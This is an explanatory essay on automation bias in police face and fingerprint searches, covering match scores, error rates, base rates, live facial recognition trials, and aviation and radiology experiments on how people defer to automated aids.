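# Automation bias: why people defer to algorithmic match scores and discount stated error probabilities

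## What a match score and an error rate say about one candidate

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability in the case warrants. It matters in criminal investigations whenever software proposes an identity and a person has to accept or reject it. Police use software to compare a fingerprint from a crime scene, or a face from security footage, with a database of known people. The software returns the most similar entries, and a trained person compares the images and decides whether any of them are from the same individual. Police rely on this person to catch the software's mistakes. Psychologists have tested how well fingerprint examiners, mock jurors and people asked to match faces do this, with mixed results.

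Judging whether someone trusts a machine too much requires knowing how much trust its output deserves. That is hard to work out for a single candidate. The software produces a match score, and its maker or a testing body publishes an error rate, but neither number is the probability that the candidate is the right person.

### From probe to candidate list

The image or print of unknown origin is called the probe. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), by a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of face recognition software, describes how the software works. It finds the face in the picture and aligns it, and then a neural network converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network to produce similar templates from photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones from photographs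 of different people. A comparison routine then measures the similarity of two templates as a single number, the match score. The photographs in the database have already been converted in the same way, so a search compares the probe's template with every stored template and sorts the results.

An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) works the same way but uses different features. Its template mainly records the positions and directions of minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or forks. A print that police take from a person's finger at a station shows dozens of them. A latent print, the kind a finger leaves on a glass or a door frame, is often partial or smudged, so an examiner commonly marks the usable minutiae by hand before the search. The AFIS ranks the stored prints by score, and the examiner compares the top ones with the latent print by eye.

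A search returns a candidate list, and someone has to decide where to cut it off. Grother illustrated the choice with a search whose eight best scores range from 3.142 down to 0.016. The software can return a fixed number of candidates, here eight, whatever their scores, or only those above a threshold. With a threshold of 3.0, the same search returns one candidate and omits the runner-up, which scored 2.998. NIST treats searches without a threshold as suited to police work after an event, and searches with one as suited to tasks like boarding an aircraft, where false positives must be rare and staff seldom step in.

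Grother described a search procedure that he attributed to Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to police. In his illustration, a first run with the score threshold at 45 returns nothing, and an optional second run at 42 returns two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. The photographs are the same in both runs. An investigator who receives only the second result can't tell from it that the first run returned nothing.

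Countries handle the list differently. In Britain, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on a new national algorithm, trained operators assess the images that a search returns, and an investigating officer reviews any match they confirm and weighs it with the other evidence. A match at that stage should count as an investigative lead, which justifies further inquiry but does not establish identity. Operators and examiners also have error rates.

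All of this is one-to-many searching, in which the software compares a probe image with every face in a database. Unlocking a phone is a one-to-one check, in which the software compares one face with one stored template, and the person holding the phone has claimed to be its owner. A search has more chances of producing a false match because anyone in the database might resemble the probe.

### Why a score of 98 is not a 98 percent chance

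Match scores from different algorithms have no common scale. Grother took two photographs of John Lennon, about five years apart, and listed the scores four algorithms gave the pair. The third column gives the false match rate at each score, which is the share of comparisons between different people that would score at least as high.

| Algorithm | Score | False match rate at that score | Outcome |
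|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | under 1 in 2,000,000 | strong match |
| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | under 1 in 2,000,000 | strong match |
| Cogent (Thales), 2014 | 2521 | about 1 in 2 | failed match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 1 in 500 | failed match |

A Paravision score of 0.4118 is strong evidence, while a higher NEC score of 0.562 is weak evidence, even though both look like fractions of one. A developer could square every score, or rescale them to run from 0 to 100, and the software would return the same lists in the same order with the same mistakes. A "98" on a screen may therefore reflect little more than how the developer chose to display the score. Thresholds have the same limitation. A British government table, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), lists a threshold of 0.64 for cameras at the port of Holyhead, but this does not mean that a person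 flagged there would be at least 64 percent likely to be a wanted person.

Rank is misleading in another way, because a fixed-length list always has somebody at the top, whether or not the right person is in the database. Grother put the algorithm's false alarm rate for such lists at 100 percent when the person in the probe is absent, since the software still returns candidates and all of them are wrong. The top candidate is then the most similar of perhaps twelve million people, so the search in effect selects a close non-match, a face or print that closely resembles the probe but belongs to someone else. In a larger database, the most similar wrong candidate will resemble the probe even more closely.

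Getting from a score to a probability takes two further pieces of information. The first is calibration. Someone has to run the algorithm on many same-person and different-person pairs of images, taken in conditions like those of the case, and count how often each kind of pair produces a score like the one in hand. Dividing the same-person frequency by the different-person frequency gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable such a score is if the two images show the same person than if they do not. The false match rates in the table cover only different-person pairs, but they can still be used to estimate how many strangers in a database would score as high. NEC's old algorithm gave the Lennon pair a score that 1 in 500 pairs of strangers would reach, which in a database of twelve million comes to 24,000 people. Even a rate of "under 1 in 2,000,000" guarantees only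 that fewer than six strangers, on average, would score as high.

The second piece is the base rate, which is how often the thing sought is present before anyone considers the evidence. In a search, this is how often the perpetrator is in the database. The odds that a candidate is the right person after the search equal the odds before the search multiplied by the likelihood ratio. No algorithm can determine the base rate from two photographs, so no match score can include it.

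### Errors per comparison, per search and per alert

A false positive is a report that two items come from the same person when they do not. A false negative is a failure to report that they come from the same person when they do. The rate of either error is the number of errors divided by some total, and published rates use different totals.

A false match rate applies to single comparisons. A rate of 1 in 1,000,000 means that one in a million pairs of different people scores above the threshold. Grother noted that Apple claims about that rate for Face ID. That is an excellent rate for a phone.

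NIST's one-to-many tests count searches instead. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, the software maker Neurotechnology's account of its results, defines the false positive identification rate as the share of searches for people not in the database that return one or more candidates above the threshold. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return them above the threshold. NIST (2021) writes this rate as FNIR(N, R, T) because it changes with the number of people enrolled (N), the number of candidates examined (R) and the threshold (T). An FNIR quoted without those three values is hard to interpret.

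An investigator assessing a candidate needs a third figure, the share of reported candidates or alerts that are wrong. A laboratory cannot measure this share in advance because it depends on whom the police search for and how often those people are in the database.

Changing the match threshold changes all of these figures. The UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) explains that a lower threshold flags more people, including more of the wrong ones, while a higher threshold misses more wanted people. It also reports 2023 findings from the National Physical Laboratory, a British testing institute, for the settings that two police forces use for live cameras. At those settings, the software had an 89 percent chance of recognising a person on the watchlist and, at worst, a 1 in 6,000 chance of wrongly flagging a passer-by against a watchlist of 10,000 images. If those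 errors are spread evenly over the list, the same false-alarm rate can be accurately reported as 1 in 6,000 per passer-by or 1 in 60 million per comparison.

### A search of one million people

Suppose police search a probe against a database of 1,000,000 people, using software whose false match rate is 1 in 1,000,000 comparisons. The perpetrator is in the database in half of such searches, and when they are, the software reports them 90 percent of the time.

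The right person then turns up in 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of searches. Each search also makes about a million comparisons with innocent people, which at one false match per million comparisons produces one false candidate on average. A hundred searches yield about 45 true candidates and 100 false ones, so about 45 of the 145 candidates, or 31 percent, are the right person.

In general, let p be the chance that the perpetrator is in the database, d the chance that the software finds them if so, N the number of people enrolled and f the false match rate. Then the share of reported candidates who are right is

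p × d / (p × d + N × f).

The software in the example has three different error rates for the same work. It errs in 0.0001 percent of comparisons. When the perpetrator is not in the database, it returns at least one false candidate in about 63 percent of searches. Of the people it reports, 69 percent are not the perpetrator.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Change to the example | Reported candidates who are right |
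|---|---|
| None | 31 percent |
| Database of 100,000 instead of 1,000,000 | 82 percent |
| Database of 10,000,000 | 4 percent |
| Perpetrator in the database 10 percent of the time | 8 percent |
| Perpetrator in the database 90 percent of the time | 45 percent |
| False match rate of 1 in 100,000,000 | 98 percent |

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. A report is 0.9 / 0.000001 = 900,000 times as probable if the candidate is the perpetrator as if not. Before the search, each person in the database had a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of being the perpetrator, because the database holds a million people and has a 50 percent chance of including the perpetrator. Multiplying odds of about 1 to 2,000,000 by 900,000 gives 0.45 to 1, which is again a probability of 31 percent. A likelihood ratio of 900,000 is very strong evidence, but the probability stays below half because the odds against each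 person were even longer before the search.

The 31 percent figure is an average over all reported candidates, and details of the particular search can change it. If the software returns exactly one candidate, the chance that it is the right one rises to 45 percent, because if that candidate were wrong and the perpetrator were in the database, the software would probably have returned the perpetrator too. About one search in five returns nobody, but this does not clear everyone in the database, since the software misses one enrolled perpetrator in ten.

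The example is simplified. It puts each person in the database once and leaves out human review, which would ideally remove some of the false candidates. It also assumes a known base rate, but in real casework nobody knows how often the perpetrator is in the database. That rate probably differs between, say, burglary by repeat offenders and a first offence by someone with no record.

The least realistic assumption is that the false match rate is the same for everyone. Face recognition regularly fails to tell identical twins apart, and Grother put twins and other multiples at 3.2 percent of US births in 2022. Rates also differ between groups of unrelated people. In one of his charts, with thresholds set for a false positive identification rate of 1 in 500 searches, the rate is 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. The software version matters too. Biometric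 Update's *NSW Police abandons Cognitec's facial recognition* reported that police in New South Wales switched off a system they had used since 2011. They had not bought the numerous updates its maker had released. In NIST's tests, an algorithm from the same company had a false match rate of 0.538 percent, or about 1 in 190 comparisons, for West African women aged 65 to 99. So even if searches average one false candidate each, many may return none and some, for particular groups, may return a great many.

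### Western Australia's live trial

Between 22 June and 31 October 2026, police in Western Australia parked marked camera vans at 43 locations and compared the faces of passers-by with a list of people they were looking for. Each face scanned was in effect one search of a small database. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* page lists a final count of 1,380,882 faces, 292 alerts and 9 incorrect alerts. The force reports the incorrect alerts as 0.00065 percent of faces scanned and cites this as evidence of high accuracy.

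That percentage is the nine errors divided by the number of faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the same errors come to 3.1 percent, or one alert in 32. In the interim figures that Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* discussed, 8 incorrect alerts were 0.0009 percent of about 905,000 faces but 3.8 percent of 209 alerts. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* called the 0.00065 percent a "false match rate", but that term refers to errors per comparison between a scanned face and a face on the watchlist. Biometric Update's earlier *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* had put the list at around 4,000 people. If it stayed near that size, the system made about 5.5 billion comparisons, and the error rate per comparison was about 1 in 600 million.

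All of these rates are correct. The rate per face is the chance that a passer-by who is not on the list triggers a mistaken alert, which was about 1 in 150,000. An officer looking at an alert needs the rate per alert. The two rates differed even more for Essex Police in England. According to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*, there was one false alert in 383,356 scans, an accuracy of 99.9997 percent, but that was one of only 61 alerts. The rates per alert are also imprecise because there were so few errors. A 95 percent confidence interval around the Essex rate reaches almost 9 percent, and the one around the Western Australian rate runs from roughly 1.4 to 5.8 percent.

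Even the higher figure is a good result. About 97 percent of the Western Australian alerts were right, against 31 percent of candidates in the example above, and the formula shows why. The list held a few thousand people instead of a million, and the force says it used a conservative threshold. There was about one correct alert for every 4,900 faces, and false alerts were some thirty times rarer. Even with the same software, an alert is less likely to be right where fewer wanted people pass the cameras. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced only 15 alerts. At the trial's average rate of error, one or two of those 15 (about a tenth) would be false.

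The count also leaves out false negatives, the people on the list who walked past the cameras without being flagged. The force's summary does not estimate their number, and the force could hardly do so without sending known volunteers past the cameras.

Critics proposed calculating the error rate per arrest instead of per face scanned. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reported an argument by Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia that nobody will know the true error rate until the 122 people arrested have been to court, and that if half escape conviction the rate will be 50 percent. But a court may acquit a person whom the camera identified correctly, so an acquittal does not show whether the face match was right. His objection to a rate per face is stronger, because that rate mostly measures how many uninvolved people walked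 by.

The Western Australia Police Force's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) holds that live facial recognition "does not constitute identification" and requires an operator and a second officer to confirm every alert before anyone acts on it. The force's public guidance lists the similarity score among the things officers consider, so the people making the decision see the raw number. Police arrested none of the nine people behind the incorrect alerts, but according to Infobae, the police commissioner said officers spoke to and questioned the person after each of those alerts. By that account, on-screen review stopped none of the nine alerts before officers approached someone.

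### What NIST's accuracy figures cover

The newest NIST round of one-to-many face tests dates from August 2026. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a biometrics company, announced that it ranked first in most scenarios, including searches of mugshots from 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. These are the vendor's claims about its own product, and a ranking does not show how often the top algorithm fails. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gave absolute miss rates of 0.15 percent for NEC and 0.10 percent for SenseTime, with the false positive identification rate held at 1 in 1,000 searches.

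NEC's figures give a very different result in the earlier example. If the perpetrator were in the database half the time, a search would yield on average 0.499 true candidates and about 0.001 false ones, so 99.8 percent of reported candidates would be right. If the perpetrator were there only one time in a hundred, about 91 percent would still be right. The best current software deserves a good deal of trust when used with a strict threshold and suitable photographs, and someone who deferred to it under those conditions would seldom be wrong.

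Police searches often lack both the threshold and the photographs. An investigative search commonly returns a list of fixed length, so the false positive rate above does not apply to it. According to the UK guide, a search of the Police National Database, a shared store of custody photographs, returns the right person somewhere in the results 99 percent of the time if that person is in the database. The operator still has to pick out the right face or recognise that it is missing.

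NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed its low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots, taken of cooperative people with staff present. The categories have since widened. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* listed mugshots, webcam images, 90-degree profiles, border photographs and kiosk photographs, some matched after ten years or more. These conditions are harder, but none of the categories covers stills from a shop's security camera. NIST tests video of uncooperative people separately.

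Grother wrote that a face recognition search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality stays within the "capture envelope", his term for limits on pose, lighting, blur, resolution and similar factors. An old photograph can be enough to make a search fail. In a test on 1.6 million photographs from airport arrivals, Clearview AI's 2024 algorithm failed to find 15.5 percent of girls and 22.3 percent of boys whose stored photographs dated from their early teens, ten years before the search.

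A poor image can produce a false match as well as a missed one. Grother showed that comparing a face only 32 by 24 pixels can yield a high score for the wrong person, and that both errors become more common as a face turns away from the camera. A threshold that holds false matches to one in a million on passport photographs is not guaranteed to do so on grainy ones. This is perhaps the most awkward fact in the lecture for investigators, because the worst probe images come from the cases where police have little other evidence.

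Fingerprint results need the same caution. NIST relaunched its one-to-many fingerprint test in 2025, and Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale in latest NIST* reported a miss rate of 0.03 percent against index-finger prints from a set of 1.6 million, with at most 1 false positive per 1,000 searches. In 2026, according to Biometric Update's *ROC tops NIST fingerprint identification benchmark*, the German company Dermalog was one of two entrants to miss nobody in one category. But the test uses exemplar prints, which officials take from a known person's fingers, so the figures do not carry over to a smudged latent print from a window frame.

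Face recognition software sometimes ranks the right person first but with a score too weak to show that the match is correct. In 2019 NIST reported that the best algorithms, given good portraits, failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1 percent of searches among 12 million people. For at least 5 percent of images, however, the right person often came first with a score so weak that true and false matches looked alike. Such results have since become less common. For his 2026 lecture, Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms, using photographs from other years, many taken at awkward angles. The algorithms ranked him first with a high score even when his face was in shadow or in full profile. Three photographs still gave poor results. With one, he ranked outside the first 50 candidates, and with another,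 only one algorithm found him, in 15th place. With the third, he ranked first but with a weak score, a result that a stranger's face can also produce.

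## What automation bias is, and when deferring to a machine is reasonable

When the top score on a candidate list is that weak, the person reading the list has to decide how much first place should count, which depends on how often the software is right with pictures that poor. Automation bias is giving the ranking more weight than that accuracy justifies. The idea comes from aviation psychology, where researchers programmed the machine's mistakes themselves and counted who followed them, which nobody can do in a criminal case.

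### The flight experiments

Aviation specialists worried about automated cockpits well before the term "automation bias" existed. In 1981 Earl Wiener asked, in the title of a seminar paper, whether "complacency" was a useful word for air safety. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces "automation bias" to a study of pilots in simulated flight that Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and two co-workers published in 1998. The pilots made two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, such as shutting down a healthy engine because a computer message names it. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it.

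People also miss things when they work unaided, so an omission can be attributed to the aid only if the same person would have noticed the problem without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) therefore compared people with and without an aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described the volunteers as 80 students, half of whom had the aid, and said the results should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design.

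*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, gives fuller results for what appears to be the same experiment. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button whenever a symbol on a map passed a waypoint, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. The map and gauges produced 100 events over eight short flights. The aid announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters warned students that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong direction at six others.

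| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | does not apply |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid got right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 percent for those without it. (The report elsewhere puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65 percent, but its own average gives 59.) Students with the aid also followed about two thirds of the six wrong directions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and one student followed none.

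The abstract of the 1999 paper says that people without an aid outperformed those with one. That is true for the six unannounced events, but the aided students did better over all 100 events. Even that comparison probably overstates how well the unaided students did, because their total only adds up if they got full marks on all six events where the aid gave a wrong direction, and they had no such directions to follow.

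A student who always obeyed the aid and never checked a gauge would have scored 88. The aided group averaged 88.67, even though they had perfectly accurate instruments on the same screen. On average, they estimated that the aid announced events correctly about 81 percent of the time and gave correct directions about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure for each was 94 percent. So people can underestimate a machine's reliability when asked and still rely on it too much while working.

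In the report's second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, always with an aid. The averages were similar, at 1.85 out of six for omission errors and 3.25 out of six for commission errors.

Skitka also used written scenarios to test whether people generally prefer computers. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other one failing. They made 18 choices, and each time the experimenters stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were, at 50, 80 or 90 percent. Choosing the computer scored +1 and choosing the gauges scored −1, and the average was 0.01. Students mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

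Skitka concluded that students in the flight simulation followed wrong directions because they failed to check the gauges, not because they read the gauges and discounted them. That is plausible, though it rests on comparing a busy task with a questionnaire. The scenarios also showed a different bias, towards whichever source indicated that people should act. In the power plant version, the average was 0.36 when the computer indicated a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The aid in the flight simulation always recommended doing something, so some of the commission errors there may reflect a readiness to act more than trust in computers.

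### What the term covers

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability in the case at hand justifies, whatever its overall record. The bias doesn't always lead to an error. Someone who accepts every top candidate without looking gives the ranking too much weight even when the top candidate is the right person. Errors also happen without the bias, because a careful examiner who weighs everything properly will still sometimes be wrong.

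Complacency, or monitoring too little, is one of several things that look like automation bias from outside. Researchers mostly studied the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), combined them in one model built around attention. The review found complacency where people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention, which fits the students with the joystick. But a person can monitor closely and still be biased. An examiner might study a smudged print for an hour and read a doubtful mark as a ridge ending because the candidate the AFIS ranked first has one there.

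Researchers differ on which errors count as automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, whereas Skitka counts the errors that follow from either as automation bias. Her broader definition suits fingerprint and face searches, where an examiner can err by accepting a false candidate or by dropping an inquiry because the search returned nobody.

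Contextual bias comes from case information that is irrelevant to the comparison. A suspect's criminal record, for example, should have no weight in a fingerprint comparison, so any influence it has is a fault. A match score is relevant to whether two images show the same person and should usually have some weight, so it is much harder to say when someone has given it too much.

Automation bias also differs from anchoring, which is the pull of any first opinion, whoever or whatever gives it. To separate the two, an experimenter has to present the same advice under both human and machine labels. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people whether each of 80 faces was a real photograph or a synthetic image. Every face came with guidance labeled as human or AI, depending on the group, and the guidance was right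 exactly half the time. People agreed with it on an average of 48.4 faces when it was labeled AI and 46.9 when it was labeled human, a difference well within chance. Their accuracy was 66 and 67 percent.

On this evidence, attributing advice to a machine added little or nothing to people's usual tendency to follow it. Pearson and colleagues found that people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones in the group given AI guidance, but not in the group given human guidance. This hints at an effect specific to machines, but finding an association in one group and not the other does not establish that the groups differ. The task was also unlike a police search, where the software usually has a long record of being right.

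### Why agreement with a wrong machine is not proof

In the same experiment, people agreed with wrong guidance on 17.3 of 40 faces. They would have made most of those errors anyway. In an earlier study with no guidance, people got about 67 percent of such faces right, which is about 13 errors in 40, so the wrong guidance added roughly four. People agreed with correct guidance on 30.3 of 40 faces, compared with about 27 they would be expected to get right without guidance, so the gains nearly offset the losses.

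An examiner who has never seen the software's answer will sometimes make the same mistake as the software. If the examiner is right 80 percent of the time on two-way decisions, and the two make their errors independently, the examiner will share a fifth of the software's wrong answers by coincidence. To show that the software influenced people, researchers need the answers people give without it, or the answer each person gave before seeing its output. Even then, a changed answer shows only that the person gave the software's answer some weight, which might have been reasonable.

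### When the machine should win a disagreement

Suppose a person and an aid each judge whether two images show the same individual. The person is right 80 percent of the time and the aid 95 percent, and their errors are independent. Both answers are equally likely in advance. Suppose also that on some hard images the aid's accuracy falls to 70 percent while the person's stays at 80 percent.

| Per 100 images | Ordinary images (aid 95 percent) | Hard images (aid 70 percent) |
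|---|---|---|
| Aid right, person wrong | 19 | 14 |
| Aid wrong, person right | 4 | 24 |
| Disagreements in all | 23 | 38 |
| Share of disagreements in which the aid is right | 83 percent | 37 percent |

In general, if a is the aid's accuracy and h the human's, the aid is right in this share of disagreements:

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)].

The share is above half whenever a is greater than h. On ordinary images, it is therefore reasonable to defer to the aid, and a person who always overruled it would be wrong in 19 out of 23 disputes. Automation researchers call this disuse, the opposite fault to automation bias. Deferring is a mistake on hard images, and a person with automation bias fails to tell the two situations apart and defers just as readily in both.

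The harm from automation bias can be hard to see in overall results. If half the images are hard, a person working alone gets 80 percent right, and a person who always follows the aid gets 82.5 percent. Anyone comparing those totals would conclude that the aid had helped. But a person who followed the aid on ordinary images and kept to their own view on hard ones would get 87.5 percent. The students in the flight simulation similarly scored better overall with the aid but made a cluster of new errors where it failed.

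The example depends on both answers being equally likely, which is rarely true of a database search. Suppose only one candidate in ten is the right person, and the aid's 95 percent accuracy and the person's 80 percent accuracy apply to true and false candidates alike. The aid reports a match and the person sees none. The prior odds of a match are 1 to 9. The aid's report multiplies them by 19 (0.95 / 0.05), and the person's rejection divides them by 4 (0.80 / 0.20), which leaves about 0.53 to 1. The aid is right in only 35 percent of these cases, even though it is more accurate than the person overall.

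It is also doubtful that the person and the aid err independently, because a blurred photograph or a close non-match may cause both to err. Suppose both are wrong on 4 ordinary images in 100, where independence would give 1. If the possible answers are again equally likely, the two disagree less often than they would with independent errors, and the aid is right in 94 percent of disagreements. However, when they agree, they are right 95 percent of the time instead of 99.

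### Sensitivity and response criterion

Advice can change a person's decisions in two ways that a single accuracy figure does not separate. It can change their sensitivity, which in signal detection theory is how well they tell matches from non-matches, or their response criterion, which is how much evidence they want before calling something a match. A cautious examiner and a bold one may have equal sensitivity and still make different mistakes.

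Let H be the share of true matches that a person calls matches, and F the share of non-matches that the person wrongly calls matches. Then sensitivity, written d′, and the criterion, c, are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z turns a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means guessing. A negative c means a tendency to answer "match", and a positive c means a tendency not to.

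An examiner with H at 80 percent and F at 20 percent has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of zero. Suppose seeing a candidate ranked first makes this examiner readier to declare a match, with no change in skill. If H rises to 90 percent, F must rise to about 34 percent. The examiner now correctly identifies more guilty people but also wrongly identifies more innocent ones. This change would look harmful in a study that counted only false matches and beneficial in one that counted only true matches.

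Pearson and colleagues used these measures unusually, counting agreement with correct guidance as a hit and agreement with wrong guidance as a false alarm. Under that coding, d′ measures how well people told good advice from bad, and c measures how readily they agreed with advice. On average, d′ was 0.90 and c was −0.28. By the researchers' own description of the coding, the negative c is a tendency to agree with the guidance, though they interpret it as a tendency to call faces real. People who ignored the guidance and got 67 percent right would have had a d′ of about 0.88 and a c of zero. So the guidance seems to have shifted participants' criterion without changing their sensitivity.

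Two judges should ideally do better than that. If their errors are independent and follow bell curves of equal spread, a standard result gives the sensitivity of the best possible combination:

d′(combined) = √(d′₁² + d′₂²).

The best combination weights each judge's impression in proportion to that judge's sensitivity (d′). In the example above, the person's d′ is 1.68, and the aid's is 3.29 on ordinary images and 1.05 on hard ones. Combined this way, they reach a d′ of 3.70 on ordinary images, or about 97 percent correct, and 1.98 on hard ones, or about 84 percent. Both results are better than the better judge achieves alone.

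That gain depends on knowing how strong each judgment is, so that a confident person can overrule a machine's weak result. If the person and the machine each give only a yes or no, and both answers are equally likely to be correct, the best anyone can do is follow the more accurate judge, which gives 95 and 80 percent. A match score could show how strong the machine's result is, but only after somebody has calibrated it on images like those in the case.

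### Whether the label blames the wrong party

Alberdi and colleagues object to much of this vocabulary. They argue that words like "complacency" and "over-reliance" imply that the operator is at fault, and so encourage managers to respond with more training when the design may be the problem. They cite Neville Moray's argument that the automated tool's characteristics are often to blame, and a suggestion by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon that people who know an aid is unreliable may choose to depend on it anyway, to save effort for their other work.

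Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks possible cancers on breast X-rays to help radiologists decide whether to recall a patient for more tests. The software led some radiologists to make more errors on some X-rays, and this could happen even to those who said they mistrusted it. The researchers describe several ways a radiologist could miss a cancer without being lazy. A very sensitive tool usually produces many false marks, and checking them leaves less time for the rest of the image. A correct mark in a cluster of obviously false ones may also look false.

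Other routes to automation bias are close to rational. Readers learn from experience that areas the software leaves unmarked seldom contain cancer, so they search those areas less. They also know that a screening programme can recall only so many women. As the software adds recalls, they may shift their criterion and demand stronger evidence before recalling anyone it has not marked. A reader who does this may miss fewer cancers in total but still miss some they would have caught without the software.

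The flight experiment gives the objection some support. Always following the aid would have scored 88, while students without it scored about 84 as they also kept a joystick on target. Following the aid was a decent policy for a student who could not manage everything at once. Checking takes effort, and an analysis that ignores this will find bias even where deferring is reasonable.

One reply is that the definition does not imply that the user is at fault. People can give a machine's output too much weight because the display is cluttered or the workload is impossible, and measuring the excess does not settle who should fix it. That is fair, but the word "bias" still suggests a flaw in the user's thinking, and a manager who hears it may well order training rather than fix the display or the workload.

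A stronger reply is that a policy that works well on average can still ignore evidence about a particular case. The students had accurate gauges in view, and at six events the gauges or the map contradicted the aid. Following a machine despite a reliable, easy-to-check sign that it has gone wrong is hard to defend as a way to be accurate. The objection does succeed when there is no such sign. If nothing about an image marks it as one of the hard ones, it is reasonable to go along with an aid that is usually right. The occasional resulting error is then bad luck, and the term "automation bias" would be useless if it covered every such error.

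Criminal identification raises a problem that did not arise in the cockpit studies. Police employ an examiner as a second judge, and other people treat the examiner's confirmation as separate evidence. In the British procedure, for instance, an investigating officer weighs a match that an operator has already confirmed. In the first version of the example, with ordinary images and independent errors, an aid's verdict is 95 percent likely to be right, and an independent person's agreement raises that to 99 percent. If the person always defers to the aid, their agreement leaves the probability at 95 percent. Deferring may be a sensible choice for the examiner, but an officer who then treats the confirmation as a second opinion is counting the software's answer twice.

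## Why machine output can seem more certain than a person's judgement

An examiner who unknowingly defers to software cannot warn the officer that the examiner's confirmation adds nothing. In 1996 Mosier and Skitka proposed three reasons why people might defer to a machine: following it saves effort, they regard it as an authority, and they shift some of the responsibility to it. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a 2001 report for the US Army, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues pointed out that psychologists explain the poor performance of human teams in much the same way. Other researchers attribute the deference to the form of the machine's answer, which comes without hesitation and often as a precise number. Each explanation has some evidence behind it, but in some experiments people trusted machines too little.

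### The expectation that machines rarely err

People tend to expect a machine to perform consistently and be right nearly always, while they expect a person to have good and bad days. Madhavan and Wiegmann discussed this contrast in a 2007 review of trust in people and in automation. Itiel Dror, who co-authored the 2026 experiment with real and synthetic faces, has described a related fallacy, "technological protection", the belief that using technology removes bias. Someone with these expectations may treat any disagreement with the software as their own mistake.

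Dzindolet and colleagues tested how much students relied on an automated detector when looking for camouflaged soldiers in photographs of terrain around an army base. Students saw about 200 photographs for three quarters of a second each, and about half contained a soldier. After each photograph, a "contrast detector" showed either "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one, and students took as long as they liked to answer. The detector was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group. The researchers estimated that students erred 27 percent of the time when the detector was wrong and 13 percent of the time when it was right. They concluded that students more often relied on the detector too much than too little.

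That conclusion doesn't follow, because anyone who gives useful advice any weight will make more mistakes when the advice is wrong. A student who always obeyed the 90 percent detector would err on 10 percent of slides. If the 27 and 13 percent figures held for the group using that detector, its members erred on about 14 percent, so they would have done better by relying on it more.

Later work also found that people underused good aids. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were 93 percent reliable and compared their results with seven statistical models of how two judges might combine their opinions. People gained less from the aid than they would have under the ideal combination.

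The flight experiment described earlier better supports the idea that expectations matter. Skitka asked the 39 students who had used the aid what they thought of it. Those who believed that following it made them more accurate also followed more of its wrong directions (a correlation of 0.59). Those who thought it gave wrong directions more often followed fewer of them (−0.44). In the text, Skitka draws the opposite conclusion from the second result, that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in her table contradict this.

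Inflated expectations cannot be the whole explanation, because on average these students underestimated the aid. Skitka's written scenarios showed no overall preference for computers over gauges, though in the aircraft version students split into two groups, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges. Closed-minded students leaned slightly more towards the computer (a correlation of 0.26). But gauges are machines too, so the scenarios are weak evidence of how people choose between a machine and a person.

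### Missing signs of doubt

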